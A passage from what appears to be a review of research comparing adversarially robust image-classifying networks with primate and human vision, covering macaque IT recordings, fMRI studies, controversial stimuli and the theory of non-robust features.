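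Researchers can't compute an input gradient for a neuron, so they build a stand-in for it. They show the monkey a large set of photographs, run the same photographs through a network, and look for a weighted sum of the network's internal activity that matches the site's firing rate:

r̂(x) = w · f(x) + b

Here f(x) is the network's activity at a chosen stage for image x, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and r̂(x) is the predicted firing rate. A common method, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

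Σ(x) [ r(x) − r̂(x) ]² + λ‖w‖²

where r(x) is the measured firing rate. The second term penalises large weights. Some such penalty is necessary because one late stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 filters at 49 positions, or 100,352 values, while the monkey may have seen only 1,000 photographs. Without the penalty, countless sets of weights would fit the data perfectly.

Researchers usually test such a model by how well it predicts responses to photographs left out of the fitting. Because the model computes firing rates from pixels, they can also follow its gradient to make an image that should raise or lower the firing, and then check the prediction in the monkey.

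### Neurons about as sensitive as a robust network

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) had thought IT neurons were unlikely to respond to perturbations as small as those used in robustness research. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, they tested this at 21 IT sites with L2 budgets of up to 10.

They first compared different stages and training budgets of ResNet-50 to find the best network to build on. They judged each by how similar its overall activity was to IT's, how accurately it predicted firing, and how its perturbations affected neurons before any fitting. The same late stage of a robust network with a training budget of 2 did best on all three criteria.

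The experiment then ran over six days. In sessions of about five hours, a monkey kept its gaze fixed while photographs and their altered versions appeared in random order, each for a tenth of a second. After each session, the group retrained the model on the new responses and used it to compute perturbations for a new set of photographs. At a budget of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

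The group compared neurons with network units by dividing the average change in a site's response by the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered photographs. Units near the end of a standard ResNet-50 changed by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive, which fits the usual view that biological vision is more robust. However, units in two robust networks with a training budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the neurons.

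The true gap may be larger, because the neurons' figures, like those for people, are lower bounds found with an approximate model, whereas the group could attack the network units directly and kept the best of 100 searches for each. Firing also varies from one showing to the next, so two responses differ even when a perturbation does nothing. To allow for this, the group counted a change as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise.

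Small perturbations could overturn a site's preference for one category over another. The group took photographs from the category that a site responded to least and altered them to raise its firing. At one site, a budget of about 2.5 was enough for pictures of dogs to match the response to the category it normally responded to most. The paper's text reports a similar average across sites, but a figure caption gives 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.6. At a budget of 10, the altered pictures drove 17 sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The altered pictures usually didn't look like members of those preferred categories.

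A budget of 1 is an average change of 0.7 grey levels. In a separate test, 50 people online saw two images in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. They detected perturbations of this size with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The small budgets in this experiment also make it unlikely that the network simply drew a new object. Guo and colleagues cite 2020 work by Tramèr and colleagues as showing that pasting in an object is easy above an L2 budget of 20, which is twice the largest budget in this experiment.

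### What sensitive neurons imply about vision

Guo and colleagues saw an apparent paradox in these results, since primate vision seems robust even though its neurons are so sensitive. They suggested that primates' object recognition might not be robust, or that the brain might correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons. Later human experiments gave some support to the first idea, though it took much larger image changes to alter people's reports than to alter the neurons' responses.

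Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, accepted the measurements but disputed the paradox. They argued that the paradox arises only if a few IT neurons carry the information about an object's category. If many neurons carry it together, a perturbation can change one neuron's preference without changing what the monkey recognises. They also pointed out that a system can be robust even if its individual neurons aren't, and vice versa.

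A small shift in many neurons can affect a decision more than a large shift in one. Suppose a decision depends on the sum of the responses of 100 neurons that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum then has a standard deviation of 10. Shifting one neuron by 3 would look large at a single electrode, but it moves the sum by only 0.3 of its standard deviation and barely affects the decision. Shifting every neuron by 0.2 in the same direction would be hard to notice at any one electrode, but it moves the sum by 20, or two standard deviations, which could reverse the decision.

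Lonnqvist and colleagues are therefore right that sensitive sites don't show that the monkey's vision is fragile. But their argument that IT must spread category information over many neurons depends on their untested assumption that the perturbations didn't fool the monkey. The comparison between single neurons and single network units is still valid and surprising, but it can't establish whether monkeys or robust networks are more robust as whole systems.

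### Moving several sites in a chosen direction

An attack on one site does not show how its neighbours respond. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to shift the activity of a group of sites, usually about ten, in a pattern chosen in advance without otherwise changing it. Two members of the team also worked on the 2023 study of category reports.

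All the perturbations came from a robust ResNet-50 with a training budget of 2, which Guo and colleagues had found to be the best match for IT. The group didn't test a standard network, so this study doesn't show whether the results required a robust network.

The six experiments used three monkeys, and each experiment took two days. On the first day, a monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, twice each. The group fitted the model overnight and used it to alter new photographs. The search rewarded predicted movement in the target direction and heavily penalised predicted movement beyond a small allowance in other directions. On the second day, the monkey saw the original and altered photographs, typically 40 times each.

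The group measured the results in units of a site's standard deviation across natural images, after applying a transformation that removes correlations between sites. Four of these units cover roughly a site's whole normal range. In one experiment, the group targeted a single site out of seven. The three target sites shown had average shifts of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 units. The first site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for the unaltered photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones.

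Four further experiments used patterns involving several sites at once, and the average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 units. That average is somewhat inflated because in three of the four experiments, eight of the ten target patterns were those the model had predicted would be easiest to produce.

For a single picture, the neurons moved at least as far off target as on target. The intended shift was about 2.5 times the average shift in each unintended direction, which works out to about 1.1 units per unintended direction. A group of ten sites has nine such directions, so their combined shift is larger by the square root of nine, or about 3.2 units. The unintended shifts varied from picture to picture, so averaging over many pictures partly cancelled them and raised the ratio from 2.5 to 4.9.

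The model also predicted larger shifts and smaller side effects than the monkeys showed, although it was generally right about which patterns would be easier to produce. Gaziv and colleagues list three possible reasons: each monkey's visual system has its own peculiarities, the network is an imperfect model of any monkey's visual system, or the fit between the network and the recorded sites is inaccurate. They explored the third by replacing the monkey with units from the network itself. Even when the fit used as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended shift was only a fifth of what the fitted model predicted. A poor fit could explain much of the shortfall, which is therefore weak evidence that robust networks and monkeys use different features.

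In the last experiment, the group imitated how the eyes jump around a scene in everyday viewing by showing eight crops from each of 12 smartphone photographs in quick succession. It altered the crops so that the responses of six sites, plotted side by side for 11 target patterns, would spell "MIT". The letters were recognisable in the recordings, and the responses shifted about as strongly as under ordinary laboratory conditions.

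### Equal prediction, unequal control

To find out whether robustness matters, researchers have to compare a standard and a robust network on the same task, using the same neurons. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, did this with two ResNet-50s. They recorded from two macaques' face patches, parts of IT that respond strongly to faces, and fitted both networks to each site's responses to 800 photographs. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

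The group then picked the five most reliable sites in each monkey. It used each network to make a series of 11 images from each of ten photographs. Each series was designed to raise a site's firing in even steps, from well below its response to the original photograph to well above it. The monkeys saw the images the next day. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured responses, with the standard deviation across sites.

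| Network used to make the images | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.86 (0.06) | 0.71 (0.12) |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.47 (0.12) | 0.31 (0.19) |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for. In the first monkey, this share was roughly 73% for the robust network and 22% for the standard one, although the two had looked interchangeable on ordinary photographs.

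A standard network can usually reach a given predicted response with a smaller pixel change, so the images made with it may have been altered less. This would help explain the weak effect on the neurons, but the standard network would still be a poor model of them, because it predicted a large change in firing when their firing changed little.

Prince and colleagues also made controversial stimuli, images for which one network predicted high firing and the other low firing. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the actual responses. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reported that images that raised the standard network's prediction and lowered the robust network's made the neurons fire less, and images designed the opposite way made them fire more, so the standard network was wrong about the direction of the change.

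In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) also judged informally that the robust network strengthened whole contours, such as face-like curves, while the standard network mostly changed textures such as fur. The comparison is also limited because contours may matter unusually much in face patches, and ten sites are a small sample of IT.

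A larger set of experiments makes it less likely that the result depends on those ten sites or on ResNet-50. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reported recordings from five macaques in IT and two earlier visual areas, V3 and V4. The study compared ten networks, including standard and robust versions of ResNet and vision transformers. Apart from the old AlexNet, most of the networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. Images made with the robust ResNet and the robust transformer consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites.

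*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, in this wider comparison, the networks that failed to control neurons tended to make very fine-grained changes, which affect neurons less. Some of these networks could still predict which images made by other networks would control neurons. So a standard network may contain much of the information needed to recognise an effective image and still be unable to produce one. The paper attributes this to how regression treats features that vary little in natural photographs.

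Robust and standard networks do not always predict brain responses equally well. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency* reports that robust networks predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons better than standard ones did. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI* found that adversarial training somewhat reduced accuracy in predicting human brain scans. Studies that rank networks only by how well they predict responses to ordinary photographs could therefore favour either kind, depending on the brain area and recording method.

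### Human brain scans

Researchers do not implant electrodes in healthy people for such experiments, so most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) fitted 14 widely used networks and several robust ones to existing scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs. The models predicted responses in areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes with similar accuracy. But perturbations with an L2 budget of 5, too faint for people to notice in a pilot test, changed the standard models' predictions drastically and the robust models' much less. Perturbations made with one standard model often did not affect the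 other models.

They take this as a reason to prefer robust models, since a model of the brain shouldn't react strongly to a change that people can't see. However, the IT sites recorded by Guo and colleagues did respond to perturbations that people couldn't detect. A voxel may well be steadier than a single site because it averages over many neurons. McNeal and Ratan Murty didn't scan anyone looking at the perturbed images, so their results describe the models and give predictions for a future experiment.

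Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) carried out such an experiment on hearing in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy across*. They compared a standard network trained to recognise spoken words with a version trained on adversarially altered cochleagrams. They fitted both to scans of 30 people listening to natural sounds, and the two networks predicted responses to new sounds about equally well. The predictions were also nearly identical, so the researchers could not have told from natural sounds which network was better.

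The group therefore synthesised sounds for which the predictions would differ. For one voxel, let a be the standard model's predictions across the set of sounds and b the robust model's. The search changed the sounds to minimise this quantity, added up over all voxels:

cov(a, b)² + ½ [ var(a) − V ]² + ½ [ var(b) − V ]²

The first term pushes the covariance toward zero, so that the two models' predictions are as close to uncorrelated as possible. The other two terms make each model's predictions vary widely between sounds, because the scanner's noise would hide small differences. The target V was five times the variance for natural sounds. The formula treats the two models alike, so it favours neither in advance. If their predictions are completely uncorrelated, they can't both be highly accurate.

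The synthesized sounds included speech-like sounds, wavering tones and dense noise. In data from 20 people whose scans were not used to synthesize the sounds, the two models' predictions correlated less for these sounds than for natural ones in nearly every voxel.

Skrill and colleagues then scanned six new people. For natural sounds, the models were again almost equally accurate. For the synthesised sounds, the standard model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, while the robust model did slightly better than it had on natural sounds. The difference appeared across almost the whole auditory cortex. *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026), a fuller account, likewise found the robust model substantially better in every region tested. Responses to natural and synthesised sounds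 also followed the same few underlying patterns, which the robust model reproduced. This makes it less likely that the synthesised sounds put the auditory cortex into a state from which little can be learned about normal hearing.

The experiment compares only one pair of networks, but it extends the monkey results to people, to another sense and to a much coarser way of measuring brain activity. Its design is also useful because both networks had to predict responses to the same sounds. In the main test by Prince and colleagues, each network had to predict the effect of images it had made itself, which put a network with bad gradients at a disadvantage.

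### What recordings add to category reports

Neural recordings avoid the main weakness of the human experiments, which is that people chose from a fixed list of answers. The monkeys in the MIT experiments only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so they had no labels to guess from. The researchers counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appeared, which leaves little time for deliberate reasoning. When neurons fire as a robust network predicts under these conditions, the network has detected something the visual system itself responds to.

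But a change in firing doesn't necessarily change what the animal sees. Guo and colleagues measured clear effects on neurons from image changes too small for people to detect. Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes to their photographs as nearly imperceptible, although the altered photographs pushed activity at some sites beyond its normal range. One explanation is that many different states of IT produce the same percept. Another is that changing activity at ten sites has little effect on perception in an area with roughly 10 million neurons. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to record from far more of IT and have the monkey report what it saw.

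Object recognition also involves areas other than IT. *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout of the Ventral* (Wehrheim and Kar, 2026) cites evidence that inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex makes object recognition worse and objects harder to identify from IT activity. A perturbation could therefore alter a subject's report through areas that none of these experiments recorded.

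Most of the perturbations in these recordings were also designed to change the activity of particular neurons rather than to make a dog look like a crab. Yuan and colleagues came closest to the human experiments with their human and monkey faces, but they didn't use a robust network. Showing a monkey the MIT group's altered animal images while recording from IT would directly test whether its neurons respond to the new animal with the same limit on pixel changes at which people start to report it.

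## Images on which robust networks and people disagree

Targeted changes work well for finding what networks and people have in common, but poorly for finding where they differ, because the search doesn't select for disagreement. Controversial stimuli, which are images that two classifiers confidently put in different categories, are suited to finding those differences.

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) made such images to compare networks as models of human vision. Ordinary test images don't help much with this, because any good classifier gets nearly all of them right, whatever features it relies on. But if one network classifies an image as a 7 and another classifies it as a 3, at least one of them must disagree with people. If people see neither digit, both networks disagree with them. Because people label the images afterwards, the method also doesn't need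 the assumption, made in ordinary attacks, that a small change leaves the correct label intact.

Suppose network A should find a 7 and network B a 3. The search looks for an image that maximises

min { pA(7), 1 − pA(3), pB(3), 1 − pB(7) }

where pA(7) is the probability that the image contains a 7 according to network A. The score is only as high as its smallest term, so A has to be confident that there is a 7 and no 3, and B has to be confident of the opposite. The search starts from random noise and has no pixel budget, so it can end far from any real image.

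Golan and colleagues also tried starting from real digits. When they changed a digit to make two standard networks disagree, the finished image still looked like the starting digit, because a small change was enough.

### Robust networks against standard ones

In the group's experiment with handwritten digits, 30 people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. In its experiment with the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, two groups of 30 people each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs. People rated how likely each of the ten categories was to be present in every image. For the main types of network, the table gives the average correlation between a network's probabilities and a person's ratings.

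| Type of network | Digits, controversial | Digits, ordinary | Photographs, controversial | Photographs, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.43 to 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.16 to 0.21 | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| Robust, L2 training | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Robust, L∞ training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Best generative or hybrid | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

On the controversial photographs, people's ratings were much closer to the robust networks' answers than to the standard networks'. On digits, only L2 training gave an advantage. On ordinary photographs, the robust networks did worse than the standard ones, partly because they misclassified more of them (13% and 18%, compared with 4% to 7%).

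The networks in the last row learn what images of each category look like, as well as how to tell the categories apart. They did best overall, although the hybrid network was not significantly better than the robust ones on the controversial photographs. No network predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. Kriegeskorte says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that this is the usual outcome, though some models are clearly less wrong than others.

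Some ratings of the tiny photographs may record a faint resemblance rather than an object that someone saw. In pilot runs, a few people gave every synthetic image a zero for all ten categories, so the researchers told participants that each image contained hints of at least one category and promised a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise.

The method worked less well when both networks were robust, and Reznik and colleagues note that the images were then often unrecognisable. This reveals a fault, since a network shouldn't confidently classify a meaningless pattern as a horse. But classifiers are trained only to separate categories from one another, not to handle images that contain no object. An unrecognisable image therefore gives little information about whether a network and people place the boundary between horses and cats in the same place.

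### Searching with an image generator

In their November 2026 study, Reznik, Sipper, Lapid and Golan searched only among pictures that an image generator can produce. They used BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The search adjusted 130 numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values, with 128 controlling the picture's details and two setting the balance between the target categories.

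If network A's target is "lion" and network B's is "container ship", the search minimises

−log pA(lion) − log pB(container ship)

The score is close to zero only when each network gives its own target a probability close to 1. The search method, CMA-ES, imitates evolution. It generates 22 candidate pictures, scores them, moves towards the better ones and repeats this for up to 500 rounds. It doesn't use gradients, which matters because some defences make a network look robust only by making its gradients useless to an attacker.

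Wei and colleagues had already used a generator in this way for standard digit networks. People's answers were nearly random for images made without the generator. When the researchers used the generator and a filter trained on people's judgments of what counts as a digit, at least four-fifths of the answers for close to 80% of the images were one of the two intended digits, although people could choose any of ten. A generator can therefore make images recognisable even when the networks are not robust, so the recognisable objects in the 2026 images are no evidence that the four classifiers resemble human vision.

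Those classifiers were the four robust ImageNet networks described at the start, all trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, and ViT-B and Swin-L are transformers. The four networks form six pairs. The group used eight categories, four animals (bird, frog, dog and lion) and four vehicles (ship, truck, car and plane), which give 56 ways to assign a different target to each network in a pair. For each combination of pair and targets, the group ran the search at least eight times and kept the three most controversial images, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

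Sixty participants remained after four were excluded for careless answers. Each judged 168 images, and every image received ten judgments. For each image, participants chose between labels for the two target categories and indicated how sure they were, with no time limit.

### How well anyone could predict the answers

No model can predict every answer if people disagree, so researchers compare a model's score with a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach on the same answers. Reznik and colleagues estimated a lower bound for this ceiling by predicting each person's choice from the majority of the other nine people who judged the image. For an upper bound, they used the majority of all ten, which gives a slightly too high estimate because it includes the answer being predicted.

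| Source of the prediction | How often it matched a participant's choice |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images that targeted it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four networks, on images that targeted two others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other participant | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | 85.9% |

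The last two rows differ because a majority vote removes some individual variation. If 90% of people choose "lion" for a picture, the majority answer matches a randomly chosen person's 90% of the time, but two randomly chosen people match each other only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

People therefore agreed well about these images, though they may not always have clearly seen the object they chose. Every picture blended two categories, and people couldn't answer "both" or "neither". If a picture is mostly blue water, people may all prefer "container ship" to "lion" without seeing much of a ship. But when people said they were certain, their choice matched the majority choice of the others about 93% of the time, so the agreement isn't just shared guessing.

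### Why the four networks had to average 50%

The networks in the first row of the table appear to predict people's choices no better than chance, mostly because of the experiment's design. The two networks targeted by an image give opposite answers, and the participant has to choose one of them. Each choice is therefore a hit for one network and a miss for the other, so half of all comparisons are hits whatever people choose.

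ResNet-101 scored 51.3%, ConvNeXt-L 50.8%, Swin-L 49.3% and ViT-B 48.6%. The average is exactly 50%, and it would have been about 50% for any four networks, regardless of their quality.

Scores in this experiment can't show how often robust networks and people disagree in general, because the search looks for pictures where one network in the pair is wrong. Four networks that each agreed with people on 99% of all the pictures BigGAN can make would still score 50% each if they made their mistakes on different pictures and those mistakes were equally easy to find.

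The four networks' scores lie within three points of each other. In the six contests between pairs, the widest split was 57.9% to 42.1%, and none differed significantly from an even split. Reznik and colleagues also simulated participants whose choices followed one network's probabilities, with enough random variation to match the disagreement among real people. That network scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images that targeted it. If one network had scored 87% with real participants, the other three would have averaged about 38%, because they would have lost most of their contests with it. So none of the four is close to being a correct model of people's choices, and none is clearly better than the others.

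The same arithmetic applies to any subset of the images, so the average score again had to be about 50%. The networks scored between 45.3% and 54.5% on pictures that all ten participants classified the same way, and between 48.0% and 52.6% on choices that people marked as certain. No network did much better than the others when people's answers were clear, but these scores are not further evidence of how large the mismatch is.

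A second measure avoids this constraint by taking confidence into account. It runs from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to a match or mismatch when the network strongly favours one category and the person is certain. The scores of two networks with opposite answers don't have to cancel out, because one network can favour its answer more strongly than the other. ConvNeXt-L (0.15) and ResNet-101 (0.10) scored significantly above zero, but Swin-L (0.07) and ViT-B (0.02) did not. The convolutional networks' confidence therefore carried a little information about people's choices even on these images, although all four networks scored far below the noise ceiling.

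### Networks that took no part in the search

Seventeen other robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard provide better evidence about robust networks in general. Reznik and colleagues didn't use these 17 to make or choose any image, so nothing forced the networks' scores towards 50%. The researchers also left out close relatives of the four original networks, such as smaller versions from the same developers.

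All 17 networks predicted people's choices better than chance, but none reached the noise ceiling. Their average was 67.3%, a little over halfway from chance to the 81.3% agreement between two people. The gap between the networks' average and the agreement between people was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The networks agreed with individuals much less than individuals agreed with each other, which answers the objection that a network might be a good model of some individual even if it is a poor model of the average person.

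The original four networks also scored higher, at 64.6% to 72.0%, on images that targeted two other networks. Much of a network's disagreement with people must therefore be specific to that network, as the metamer experiments also showed. A researcher who tests a network only on images made for other networks will miss those disagreements.

The 17 networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people, so they evidently don't share a single set of category boundaries that people lack. But by a rough calculation from the other figures, they would agree only about 60% of the time if their mistakes were independent, so many robust networks probably misclassify some of the same pictures.

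More robust networks were not better at predicting people's choices. The 17 networks' accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%, wide enough to reveal a trend. The group correlated each of two measures of agreement with people against three network properties: size, accuracy on clean images, and accuracy under attack. The six rank correlations fell between −0.31 and 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 networks, a true correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 could easily go undetected. But among the original four networks, the least robust, ResNet-101, agreed with people significantly more often than the most robust, Swin-L, on images that targeted neither. Feather and colleagues had also found only a weak relation between robustness and how well people recognised metamers.

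The 67.3% applies only to pictures chosen because robust networks disagree about them. Nearly all of these networks would agree with people on clear photographs of a lion or a ship, so the figure does not estimate how often networks and people disagree on everyday images.

### Sharing features without sharing boundaries

These results seem to conflict with the MIT experiments, in which people often reported the category that a robust network had been used to produce. Reznik and colleagues explain the difference by noting that adversarial training constrains a network only near its training images and doesn't directly determine where category boundaries lie further out. An L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 change of at most about 6, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Most of the space between a photograph of a lion and one of a ship is therefore outside the region that the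 training covers, and a generated blend of the two can easily fall there.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the MIT images were outside that region too. Gaziv and colleagues used a pixel budget of 30 with a guide trained at a budget of 3, and its gradients still produced changes that altered what people saw.

A second part of the explanation is that a network can respond to the same features as people but weigh them differently. Suppose a network and a person both use manes as evidence for lions and hulls as evidence for ships, but the network gives manes twice as much weight as the person does. If a picture has a faint mane and a fairly clear hull, the network may classify it as a lion while the person sees a ship. They place the boundary between lions and ships differently, but adding a stronger mane makes "lion" more likely for both, so a targeted change computed with the network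 will still work on the person.

Perturbation experiments mainly test this shared response to a change, whereas controversial stimuli test the balance of evidence where it is most delicate. A feature that pushes both networks, as well as people, strongly towards "lion" can't make the networks disagree, so the search for controversial stimuli avoids it. That leaves the evidence on which the two networks differ. A robust network can therefore do well in perturbation experiments and badly on controversial stimuli.

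Robust networks and people can also disagree about images that are close to natural ones. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit network proven to keep the correct original label for at least 87% of test images, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used an automatic method to alter 100 digits within this limit, moving each image towards a similar image of a different digit. The network still gave the original label for 96% of them, but it agreed with people's labels for only 63%. For 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%. The limit was large enough to allow one digit to be changed into another. An L∞ limit of 4/255 is about 25 times smaller, so this problem should be much rarer for the ImageNet networks.

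The two ImageNet studies also differ in several ways that could affect how well people and networks agree:

| | Gaziv and colleagues | Reznik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | L2, budgets of 1, 3 and 10 | L∞, budget of 4/255 |
| Images | Photographs altered within a pixel budget | Generated pictures with no pixel budget |
| Search | Follows one network's gradient | Uses two networks' answers, without gradients |
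| Competitor to the target category | The original object in the photograph | The category favoured by another robust network |
| Answers to choose from | 9 | 2 |
| Viewing time | 0.2 seconds | Unlimited |

The type of training may matter most. L2 training produced better guides in the MIT study and also did better in the 2020 digit experiment. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other kinds of robustness. If L2 networks agreed more with people on such pictures, part of the apparent conflict would disappear.

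People could study each picture for as long as they liked and still chose differently from the networks, so haste can't explain the disagreement.

The 2026 experiment also included no standard networks for comparison. It shows that robust networks agree with people much less than people agree with each other, but not whether adversarial training brought the networks closer to people. The 2020 experiment with tiny photographs suggests that it did, because robust networks predicted people's ratings much better than standard ones did. Reznik and colleagues have published their images and all 10,080 judgments, so anyone can test this by running standard ImageNet networks on the same images.

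## Why robust networks find changes that people see

Adversarial training uses no data about people except the category labels, yet its gradients lead to changes that people see. The best-known explanation is that standard networks rely partly on patterns that predict the category but that people barely use. Adversarial training makes those patterns too unreliable for the network to use, and the patterns that remain are closer to the ones people use.

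### Predictive patterns that people ignore

This idea comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Suppose there are two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) over all images x is above zero, so f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker changes every image, within the pixel budget, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. A fragile feature, which they call "non-robust", is useful on unaltered images but not after such an attack. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so the network learns both robust and fragile features.

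"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment to show that fragile features exist in real photographs. The researchers used a standard network to perturb each image slightly toward a wrong category, then labelled it with that category, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

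| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed toward a random category and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward a fixed wrong category and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence, because there a network that learned from the visible objects would give wrong answers. If every training picture of a dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify the dogs in the test as cats. The 43.7% and 64.4% must therefore come from the faint perturbations, so their patterns must also occur in real photographs of the categories.

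The same idea helps explain why perturbations made for one standard network can also fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images of this kind. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original network, as expected if they pick up the same fragile features as that network.

Not every adversarial perturbation works this way. Ilyas and colleagues note that another researcher had built adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of network weights. Neither kind should affect people much, because people don't share one network's blind spots and make little use of fragile features. They do make some use of them, since Veerabadran and colleagues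 found that standard-network perturbations slightly bias people's choices.

### What robust gradients look like

Researchers noticed that robust networks' gradients looked meaningful years before the MIT group measured the effect on people. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed input gradients as pictures. Standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. When they changed images along these gradients with a large pixel budget, the robust networks' images often looked like members of another category. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) then used one robust classifier to generate pictures, fill in missing regions and sharpen blurred images, simply by raising category scores.

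The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that claims about robust networks and human vision rested mostly on visualisations like these, and called for a proper study with people. The MIT experiments provided much of what it called for.

Tsipras and colleagues attributed the effect to invariance. People ignore small pixel changes, and adversarial training makes a network insensitive to them too, so the two become more alike. This explanation is true but incomplete, because a network could be insensitive to every small change and still respond to large changes that mean nothing to people. The simplest case, a linear classifier, shows more exactly which features the classifier still uses after adversarial training.

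### The linear case

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, giving the score w · x + b. A positive score means category +1 and a negative score means −1. The margin, y(w · x + b), is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w · δ), and this dot product equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The most harmful perturbation of L2 size ε therefore points directly against the correct answer along w, and it lowers the margin by exactly

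ε‖w‖

The inner search of adversarial training has an exact solution here, so the training problem becomes

min over w and b of the average of ℓ( y(w · x + b) − ε‖w‖ )

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the margin grows. This is ordinary training with a charge of ε for each unit of length in the weight vector. A weight is worth its cost only if it adds enough to the margin. Training shrinks weights that add a lot of length and little accuracy.

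For a linear model, an L∞ limit of ε on the perturbation gives a penalty of ε times the sum of the absolute weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) and *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) show that, in general, the penalty uses the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The L2 norm is its own dual, so an L2 limit penalizes the L2 length of the weights. A penalty on absolute weights favours a few large weights, while a penalty on L2 length favours many small ones spread over pixels that vary together, such as those in an object's outline. This may partly explain why L2-trained guides worked better on people in the MIT study, although deep networks are far from linear.

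### A worked example

Suppose photographs of two kinds of animal differ in two features. Within each category, the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second 0.0001, so their standard deviations are 1 and 0.01. The category averages are +1 and −1 on the first feature, and +0.001 and −0.001 on the second. Suppose also that people use only the first feature, so their weights are (1, 0).

If both features follow a normal distribution and are independent within a category, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. The weights are 1/1 = 1 for the first feature and 0.001/0.0001 = 10 for the second. The second feature raises accuracy only from 84.1% to 84.3%, yet it gets ten times the weight because it varies so little.

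On natural images, this standard readout, (1, 10), gives almost the same output as the human one. Its output has a variance of 1 + 10² × 0.0001 = 1.01, and its correlation with the human readout is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. But its gradient points almost entirely along the second feature. A step of length 1 along the gradient changes the network's output by about 10 and the human readout's output by only about 0.1.

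Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does in this kind of problem. For small L2 budgets, and after a slight simplification of the problem, the network learns the true averages but replaces each true variance v with

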